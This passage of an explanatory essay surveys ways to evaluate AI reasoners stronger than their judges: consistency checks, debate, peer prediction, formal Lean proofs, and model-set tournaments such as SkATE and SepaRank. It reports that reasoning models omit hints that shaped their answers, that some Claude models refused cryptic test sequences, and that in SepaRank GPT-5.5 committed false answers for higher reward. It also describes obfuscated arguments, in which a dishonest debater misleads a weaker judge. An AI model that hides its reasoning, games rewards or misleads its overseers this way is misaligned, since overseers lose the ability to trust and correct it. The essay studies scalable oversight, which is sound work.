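Making a model think for longer doesn't reliably make its judgment sounder. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that have no separate reasoning phase, or with the same model when that phase was off, and found no less bias in the reasoning models. Bias also didn't decline as the models used more reasoning. But no set of calls averaged more than about 3,400 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, so much longer reasoning might have a different effect. Simply telling models to restate every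 number in the problem before answering looked more promising. Anchoring fell slightly on all five problems, though the effect just missed statistical significance.

A demand for plain language can distort the evidence too. In one of Khadangi and colleagues' experiments, expressions of shame appeared in about 42% of answers under ordinary therapy conditions. In another group of sessions, the models had to call themselves "the model" and use an operational, unemotional style. None of those 175 answers expressed shame, though 60% still referred explicitly to training. A judge who had asked for plain, impersonal explanations would have seen a calmer model because of her own instruction. Requiring simplicity also becomes a handicap when an idea has no simple statement. A physicist who isn't allowed to use mathematics has to leave out the argument for quantum mechanics or replace it with an analogy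 that is partly false.

Even a clear explanation may not describe how the reasoner reached its conclusion. Kraishan cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced their answers. People with delusions also give reasons for their beliefs. An explanation is most useful when the judge can check each step without trusting the reasoner, because it then supports the conclusion even if the reasoner reached it another way. For example, a reader who checks a valid proof by a mathematician with delusions has good reason to believe the theorem, but the proof does not support the mathematician's unrelated claims.

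## Checking answers one could not have found

Checking a proof step by step takes much less ability than finding it, and many other problems have the same asymmetry. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that the 21-digit number 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those factors. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer on paper in an hour or two. An evaluator can use this asymmetry to test a reasoner far more able than she is, without impairing it first.

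The asymmetry is strongest when a correct answer comes with complete evidence, as Cole's factors do. A formal proof also provides complete evidence, because it is written in a language strict enough for a program to check every step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

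Forecasts, such as an astronomer's predictions of eclipses, are easy to check once the outcomes are known. But a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 70% was accurate, since such events should fail to happen three times in ten. Even if 100 independent forecasts of 70% are all accurate, anywhere from 61 to 79 of the events could easily happen, so an evaluator needs a long record to notice a modest error.

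Answers about strategy or ethics are much harder to check, as is advice whose effects take decades to appear. A chess player can verify a claim that checkmate can be forced in three moves, but not a claim that a quiet move is the best on the board. A company sees how its chosen strategy turned out, but not how the rejected ones would have. In ethics, people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the answer, so no event would settle the question.

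For many problems, a wrong answer has a short refutation even though a correct one has no short confirmation. Suppose a reasoner claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The formula gives primes for every value from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false. This counterexample is a witness of error, a short piece of evidence that shows an answer is wrong and that an evaluator can check by itself.

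### Answers that contradict one another

An evaluator without a counterexample may still notice that several answers cannot all be right. Suppose a forecasting system gives event A a probability of 0.6, event B 0.5, and "A or B" 0.4. Whenever A happens, "A or B" happens too, so "A or B" should have a probability of at least 0.6.

The evaluator can't tell which of the forecasts are wrong. Raising the forecast for "A or B" to 0.6 would be enough to remove the contradiction, but if 0.4 is right, the forecasts for A and B are both too high. Either way, at least one of the three numbers is off by 0.1 or more. Someone who could bet at the system's own odds would profit whatever happened. She could buy a ticket worth $1 if A or B happens for 40 cents, and sell a ticket worth $1 if A happens for 60 cents. She gains 20 cents immediately, and if A happens, the $1 she collects covers the $1 she owes.

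Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a test for systems whose individual answers nobody can mark. In a consistency check, the system answers several related questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule. If its answers break the rule, at least one is wrong.

The one clearly superhuman model tested was Leela, a chess engine that starts with a handicap when it plays grandmasters. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay about the same after Leela's recommended move, since the rating already assumes the best play.

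Leela's ratings were usually consistent. Its ratings of the same pawnless position in different orientations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.2% of 200,000 cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.08%. Playing its recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 2.6% of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.02%. The rare failures could be severe. Rotating one position changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's recommended move reduced Black's estimated chance from 68% to 0% and allowed a checkmate.

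Four times as much search only halved the number of failures. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to find troublesome positions instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to 40 times as many. A low failure rate on random questions therefore gives little reassurance about a system that may face an opponent who searches for its weaknesses.

In the forecasting test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered questions about events that had not yet happened. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and rewording a question should not change the answer. If a quantity can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, its forecasts should not move the other way over time. Forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule, so P(A given B) × P(B) should equal P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often the models violated each rule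 by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Fluri and colleagues take GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule as a sign that complicated checks may continue to reveal errors as models improve. But that check is also stricter than the others. It scores violations by the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

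The legal tests used the same approach on questions without an agreed answer. A model that predicted violations of the European Convention on Human Rights was fairly stable when the researchers reworded a random fact of the case, but half of its "no violation" verdicts changed when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, using both their original records and altered versions. In about 5% of cases, it denied bail on the original record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

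All these language models are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is less dated. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a later paper by Paleka, Tramèr and other colleagues, scores a forecaster by how much a trader could earn from its contradictions. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate when their forecasts were compared with the actual outcomes.

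Consistent answers can all be wrong, though. A program that answers 50% to every question about probability passes the negation, rewording and Bayes checks perfectly without using any information about the events. Consistency is linked to accuracy among systems meant to forecast well, but that link could disappear if developers trained systems to pass the checks. The checks can also miss a settled delusion, since someone who has believed for years that his wife is an impostor may have adjusted his other beliefs to fit.

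### Criticism in place of an answer key

Consistency checks find mistakes but don't produce a score for ability. Marro and colleagues try to derive such a score from witnesses of error. They call the situation in which ordinary benchmarks stop working the "post-comprehension regime", and their method offers a substitute for each of the four human abilities whose loss would cause it.

| What people can no longer do | What the method uses instead |
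|---|---|
| Write questions hard enough for the best models | Questions that models write |
| Verify a proposed answer key | Answers that stand until someone shows an error |
| Assess a complete answer | Judgments about one alleged error at a time |
| Tell a hard question from a badly posed one | Difficulty estimated from which models fail |

One model writes a question and its answer, and all the other models look for faults in both. The answer may contain an error or omit steps that a reader needs to check it, and the question may be ambiguous or contradictory. A single fault excludes the question if the judges confirm it. This keeps a model from winning with nonsense or with questions it can't answer itself.

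Another model then answers the question or gives up. The model that wrote the question can accept the answer or criticise it, but must support any criticism with specific evidence, such as a counterexample or a step that does not follow. The two models may argue the point for up to five turns each, and then a panel of uninvolved models votes. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide. They look at the disputed claim, the evidence and the exchange, and do not have to certify the whole answer. If they can't decide, the episode doesn't count.

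The results go into a rating model. The probability that an answer survives is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β* − *α* − *δ*))

where *β* is the answering model's strength, *α* is how hard the author's questions usually are to survive, and *δ* is how much this particular question differs from that. This is the item response model used for exams, with difficulty split into two parts. Marro and colleagues considered a separate rating for critics but gave it up, because a surviving answer looks the same whether the question was easy or the critic missed a mistake.

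Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. People with master's or doctoral degrees spent about 90 hours settling disputes. DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview formed a leading group, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. Ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the others, while the overall win rate predicted 65%.

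Models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 are easy to rank, so these correlations don't show that the method can separate two systems of similar strength. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o replaced the human judges, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. Marro and colleagues offer these weaker judges as a stand-in for people judging superhuman systems. The stand-in is reasonable, but the disputes in the trial were all of a kind that educated people could settle, with help from language models if they wished, and people might not be able to settle disputes between two superhuman mathematicians.

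An answer can also survive criticism and still be wrong. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong and the critics never reject a right one. If they catch 90% of the errors, about 2% of the surviving answers are wrong. If they catch half, 11% are. Marro and colleagues looked for undetected errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. About 4% of the pairs were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that involved GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between leading models. The low rate between leading models is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that both models make.

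The rule about missing steps matters most for a superhuman reasoner. An answer loses if the judges can't check it within their budget, even if it is right. A reasoner whose best ideas take too long to explain is therefore at a disadvantage, and its rating measures how well it can solve problems in a way that weaker judges can check.

### Specialists and reviewers with partial knowledge

People who can't recognise the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can say that it isn't a heart disease. Such partial judgments are enough to estimate a system's accuracy.

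Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. If the system's answer is wrong, it has a one-in-three chance of being ruled out. If the specialists rule out 5 of the system's answers in 100, the system has probably given about 15 wrong answers, so its accuracy is about 85%. With *K* options, the estimated error rate is *K* − 1 times the share of answers ruled out.

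To match the precision of a full answer key, the evaluator in this example needs about 3.4 times as many judgments, and with ten options she would need more than ten times as many. The calculation also depends on the choice being random. If specialists mostly exclude absurd options that no competent system would pick, they will catch few errors and the system will look better than it is. Each specialist must also be right within her own field. If the system has found a heart condition that no cardiologist can detect, the cardiologist will wrongly rule out its answer, as the doctors did with the invisible cancer in Manheim's example.

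Peer prediction doesn't require even this much knowledge. Economists developed it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify, by scoring each person on how well their report predicts someone else's. In a simple version, two reviewers' score is the rate at which they agree about the same proof, minus the rate at which their verdicts match on different proofs. If two lazy reviewers each call 90% of proofs valid at random, they agree 82% of the time. Their verdicts on different proofs match just as often, so they score zero. Suppose instead that half of the proofs are valid and two careful reviewers are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on only 68% of the proofs, but their verdicts on different proofs match 50% of the time, so they score 18 percentage points.

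Peer prediction can reward reviewers who agree for a bad reason. If half of the proofs are long and both reviewers approve exactly those, they always agree when they judge the same proof and score 50 points, far more than the careful pair. Related models may share shortcuts like this one. Peer prediction can expose careless or random judgments, but an evaluator who uses it on related models needs other evidence that their agreement comes from the subject matter.

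### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that each system would point out the other's errors, and that the judge could recognise errors she could not have found herself.

For example, suppose two systems agree on the starting point of a 17-million-step calculation but disagree on the result. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, the dispute lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. She repeats this with the disputed half until a single step is left, which takes at most 25 rounds. By checking that step herself, she learns which system gave a wrong value without doing the rest of the calculation.

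In an idealised debate, a judge with modest computing power can settle a much larger class of problems than she could by checking a single adviser's claims on her own. In the original theory, the honest side had unlimited computing power, which no real system has. Marro and colleagues cite later work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showing that, for a broad class of problems, a judge with limited resources can settle disputes between systems over problems she could not have solved herself.

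Real arguments don't always divide so neatly. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long case for a false conclusion and every step looks plausible. The honest debater knows that something must be wrong but can't find the faulty step any better than the judge can. If one step in 100 is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments either, because some true conclusions need them.

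Experiments with weaker judges have had mixed results. Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments did not help. Two years later, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. With a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time instead of 60%, and weaker language models were right 76% of the time instead of 48%.

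In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could quote the story and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges mainly lacked information. With a superhuman reasoner, the judge may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024. Debate worked better than a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with letting the weak judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results on other tasks were mixed. So the evidence for debate is weakest for the kind of gap that a superhuman reasoner would produce, except where a dispute depends on a witness that the judge can check.

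### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

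Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. OpenAI warned that some results without such proofs could contain errors, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problem in an internal audit, while other reports credit outside experts. The sign error is a good example of a witness because it is small and easy to check, yet it was enough to force the withdrawal of three papers.

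Readers have to find such errors, and many of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". A verdict like this is of little use unless it identifies a specific mistake, because otherwise the reader has nothing to check and can only choose which of two AI systems to believe. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven of interest, only one of which had a formal proof.

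Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### What a formal proof settles

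A Lean proof is a chain of small logical steps, and a short program called the kernel checks every one of them. *Lean*, a presentation by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, emphasizes that users need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automated tools. They don't need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof either. The kernel itself could have faults, and Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This is why the non-profit that develops Lean could declare "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its announcement.

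The kernel doesn't check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Buzzard's project for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural way to state the theorem is that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so this statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of a weaker result than the theorem.

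Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim they have checked all of the important ones. The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its code proves the statement, presumably because a careless mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

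Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could believe that the kernel had confirmed the conjecture. In mid-November, Xena wrote that nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statements with those in OpenAI's papers, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

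Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system asked to turn a written proof into Lean can succeed by finding a different proof. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code represents a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, the theorem would be no less certain, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true could be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

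Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than deciding whether programs halt. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with its translation, which is usually enough to establish what the kernel has confirmed.

People also have to decide whether the theorem answers the question they care about. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another million-dollar prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a highly critical blog post, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this form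 counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If the objection is right, the prize problem is still open even if the kernel accepts every line of the code.

A correct proof shows that the system could solve that problem under the conditions it had. To estimate the system's ability, evaluators also need to know which problems it failed and how hard they were. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures, which the company says number in the thousands. Evaluators can't tell from the manuscripts alone whether the system solved the hardest of the 4,000 problems or only the ones that people had neglected.

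## Measuring without a human yardstick

Someone who has confirmed that a proof is correct still has to judge how hard the problem was. Human-calibrated tests base difficulty on how many people fail a question or how long the successful ones take, which doesn't work for problems that no person can solve. Evaluators can instead compare systems with one another, calculate a problem's difficulty from its structure, or use problems that no one has solved yet. None of these methods requires the reasoner to perform below its best, but the results are harder to interpret without a human comparison.

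### Questions that models set for one another

A relative rating is a score based on how systems perform against one another, like an Elo rating in chess. A similar contest in reasoning needs questions, and in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), the competing systems wrote them.

In each round of SKATE, every language model writes a short computer program and asks what it prints. A computer runs the program to find the answer, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the question. That model also supplies nine wrong answers. A filter rejects any question too similar to one the same model has already asked. Each model, including the question's author, chooses between the right answer and three of the wrong ones, and repeats this with different selections until its success rate is fairly certain. If two models' rates on a question differ by less than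 five percentage points, they draw. Otherwise, the model with the higher rate wins. TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, combines the results.

Gould and colleagues ran 50 rounds with six models, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead. They also tested whether weaker models can examine stronger ones. The four weakest models played among themselves, then Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered their questions without setting any. The questions separated these two models, and the ranking hardly changed when they also set questions. A weak model can set a hard question of this kind because it only has to write the program, not predict the output correctly.

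Models tend to have an advantage on the questions they wrote. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that the model that wrote them could usually answer, most models did best on their own questions. An overall ranking can also hide large differences on individual questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Sonnet 3.5, but on one question it was always right and Sonnet 3.5 was always wrong.

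A more serious limitation is that SKATE only works for questions a computer can grade. In this version, a model that is allowed to run code can answer every question without reasoning. The models may also all share a weakness that none of them tests.

### A contest without a judge

SepaRank, which researchers at Princeton published in July 2026, does without a judge altogether. Critique-resilient benchmarking still needs someone to rule on alleged errors, but SepaRank uses only the players' own statements. A round works as follows:

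1. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer.
2. The other models taking part, the solvers, each report a probability that the committed answer is "yes".
3. The proposer's reward is the variance of these reports, which is large when the solvers disagree.
4. Each solver's loss is the squared difference between its report and the committed answer, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0.

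Every model takes a turn as proposer. Its total gives equal weight to its rewards as proposer and its losses as solver, after both are put on the same scale.

One question in the experiments was whether Windsor, in Canada, lies farther south than Detroit. If five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.58 and the variance is about 0.126, about half the maximum of 0.24 for five solvers. The answer the proposer committed to affects the solvers' losses but not the proposer's own score, which is 0.126 either way.

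| Solver's report | Loss if the commitment is "yes" | Loss if it is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A solver that always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 every time, so it does better than a confident solver that is often wrong. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the experiments, had an average loss of 0.388.

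The variance rule discourages useless questions. If every solver finds a question easy, their reports are nearly the same and the proposer gets almost no reward. The same should happen if the proposer asks whether it is thinking of an even number, because solvers that know they can't tell will all report 0.5. GPT-5.4-nano reported 0.5 when asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is odd.

Eleven models from five companies played ten 20-round games in each of two versions. In one version, proposers wrote programs that returned one of two values, and in the other they wrote questions in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 came top in both, and GPT-4o mini came last. The models' results correlated at 0.94 with their average scores on other benchmarks.

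However, as in Marro and colleagues' trial, the models differed too much in ability for this to be a demanding check. In the ordinary-language version, many models with similar scores were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers also saved money by running every model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly under this limit but better in a later experiment with reasoning. The published ranking therefore describes weakened versions of the models, although the method does not require weakening them.

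### When false answers pay

A proposer in SepaRank doesn't have to commit to the true answer. In the program version, the researchers could check commitments by running each program, and the output matched the commitment 87% of the time. Proposals with false commitments earned the proposer 2.4 times as much reward as those with true ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out what the program returned while others expected a trick.

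Solvers also lose points for reasoning correctly when the proposer commits to a false answer. If the proposer commits to "no" for a program that returns "yes", a solver that works out the true answer and reports 0.95 loses about 0.90. GPT-5.5, the highest-ranked model, was also the least honest proposer, and alternated true and false commitments on the same kind of program. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true answer 97.5% of the time and put comments in most of its programs. It ranked lower than the researchers expected, mainly because of its results as proposer.

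In another experiment, solvers could see who had asked each question. One proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max then answered 0.5 to a later question from the same proposer, because it could no longer predict which answer the proposer had committed to. This was sensible in the game but does not show what the model knew about the subject.

The designers regard understanding other agents as part of intelligence, so they want the game to reward some of it. But an evaluator who wants to know how well a model reasons would have to separate its reasoning from its skill at predicting or misleading opponents. In the program version, she could run each program and throw out false commitments. For questions in ordinary language, SepaRank would need a judge after all, to decide which answers are true.

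A proposer can also exaggerate a small difference between solvers by joining many questions into one. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 independent facts and another is 90% sure. On any single fact, the variance of their reports is 0.002. If the proposer asks whether all 20 are true, the solvers should report about 0.82 and 0.12, and the variance rises to about 0.12. The researchers point out that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, since answering it requires getting every part right.

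Even an honest contest gives only relative scores. SepaRank measures each model against the average of the field, so the scores could stay the same if every model became much better by the same amount. Keeping old models in the contest would show how far new ones have advanced, but not how any of them compare with people.

### Difficulty calculated from the problem

Intrinsic difficulty is computed from the structure of a problem, so it doesn't depend on who has solved it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, applies this idea to language models with C-test ONE, in which the test-taker gives the next terms of a sequence, as in many IQ tests. The theory behind C-test ONE starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A very short program can produce the first thousand odd numbers, but a program for a thousand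 random digits usually has to list nearly all of them.

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the original C-test in 1998. They generated series of letters with programs in a very simple language and took the length of the shortest program they could find as the difficulty. They accepted a series only if it had one reasonable continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two about equally simple rules continue it differently. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, but d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice.

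In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same theory to define intelligence for agents that act. Their measure adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. This is one answer to the objection that there is no neutral way to weight all possible goals and environments.

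Nobody can use the Legg–Hutter measure directly, because no general method can calculate *K*. Hernández-Orallo also objects that most of the sum comes from simple, uninteresting environments. The weighting is also less neutral than it looks, since Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the result can depend drastically on the programming language used to measure length.

C-test ONE uses a different measure, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that also counts running time. Each program that produces the answer has a cost, and the cheapest one sets the Levin complexity:

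*Kt* = length in bits + log<sub>2</sub>(running time)

This formula comes from a method of searching for a solution when nothing else is known. The searcher runs all possible programs in turns and gives longer programs less time. A successful program of length *L* that runs for *T* steps will turn up after at most about 2<sup>*L*</sup> × *T* steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is *L* + log<sub>2</sub> *T*, so ten more bits of difficulty mean about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>) times more search.

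### An examiner that starts with the answer

C-test ONE replaces the simple programming language with a small language model, the reference model. A "program" is a description in words, such as "the odd numbers". Its length depends on the probability that the reference model assigns to those words, given the start of the sequence. A description with a probability of one in 1,024 is 10 bits long. The running time is the number of tokens that the model uses to work out the continuation.

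One of the test's sequences cycles through Michelin stars, tastes and days of the week. The test-taker sees 13 terms, beginning with "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". They include four tastes, and the next term is the fifth, umami. Without help, the reference model Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The hint "basic tastes" didn't correct this, but "5 basic tastes" did. The sequence's difficulty is 41.8 bits, the sum of 31.6 bits for that hint and 10.2 bits for the 1,184 tokens the model used.

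The examiner can set problems that it couldn't solve because it begins with the rule. The procedure has four steps:

1. A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes a rule and the sequence that follows from it, and then applies the rule again several times to check that the result is the same.
2. It looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently.
3. The test shows more terms until every rival it found costs clearly more than the intended rule.
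4. The reference model receives the visible terms with a hint or a full description of the rule. If it then produces the right continuation, it certifies the sequence.

Applying a rule is usually easier than discovering it, much as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. Of 151 sequences, 107 passed the first check, and 71 of those also had no close rival. Qwen3-14B certified 51 of the 71.

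Hernández-Orallo gave the sequences to twelve language models. Each had three attempts, and an attempt counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right.

| Difficulty in bits | Sequences | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

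The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. The method calculated the difficulties without using any of the twelve models' results, so this correlation is good evidence that the method can predict which sequences will be hard for these models. The models' abilities on this test also correlated strongly with Epoch AI's general index of capabilities (0.87 across the ten models in both).

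The experiment provides almost no evidence for including running time. Without running time, the correlation is −0.78, and even the length of a rule in characters gives a correlation of −0.70. The logarithm grows so slowly that the largest allowance, 12,000 tokens, could add only 13.6 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in longer tasks.

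### The 190-bit window

A test can measure future systems only if it has problems that present systems usually fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the estimated success rate falls to one in three at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest certified sequence has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits the supra-intelligence window. In theory, it leaves room to measure systems far more able than GPT-5.6 Sol.

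But the window contains only ten sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts on them right and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few sequences, its true rate could be from 3% to 56%. The calculated difficulty is probably too high for two of the ten, because Qwen3-14B needed long lists that stronger models may have already learned. The six strongest models solved those two on most attempts.

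The window also depends on the choice of reference model.

| Reference model | Certified sequences | Correlation with success | GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one in three | Hardest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 190 bits | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 178 bits | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 283 bits | 190 bits |

The window shrinks to 9 bits with Phi-4-reasoning and disappears with Qwen3-8B, because even Qwen3-8B's hardest sequence is too easy for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the ranking of the twelve models stays nearly the same with all three.

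Changing the reference model also changes the size of a bit. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times as large as those measured with Qwen3-14B. A difference of 10 bits on the Qwen3-14B scale, or a thousandfold increase in search, is therefore 14.6 bits on the Qwen3-8B scale, or a 25,000-fold increase. Both increases apply to a search guided by the reference model, so they don't measure how much work a stronger model would have to do.

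Some failures were unrelated to a sequence's difficulty. Certain Claude models refused to answer, perhaps because the cryptic sequences resembled attempts to get around their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo used a setting in which another model takes over after a refusal. He estimates that this happened for about two-fifths of Claude Fable 5.1's answers, so its result partly reflects a different model. Other attempts ended when a model ran out of tokens. He counted unanswered attempts as failures, but excluding the unanswered attempts of Claude models with this setting didn't change the overall correlation.

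Three of the 51 sequences had a simpler continuation than the intended one. In one, part of each term was the last digit of a Fibonacci number, but the five visible terms used 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so a solver would naturally continue with 8 and 13. The answer key had 8 and 3. Without the three faulty sequences, the correlation strengthens to −0.84. Searching for rival rules reduces the number of bad answer keys but doesn't eliminate them.

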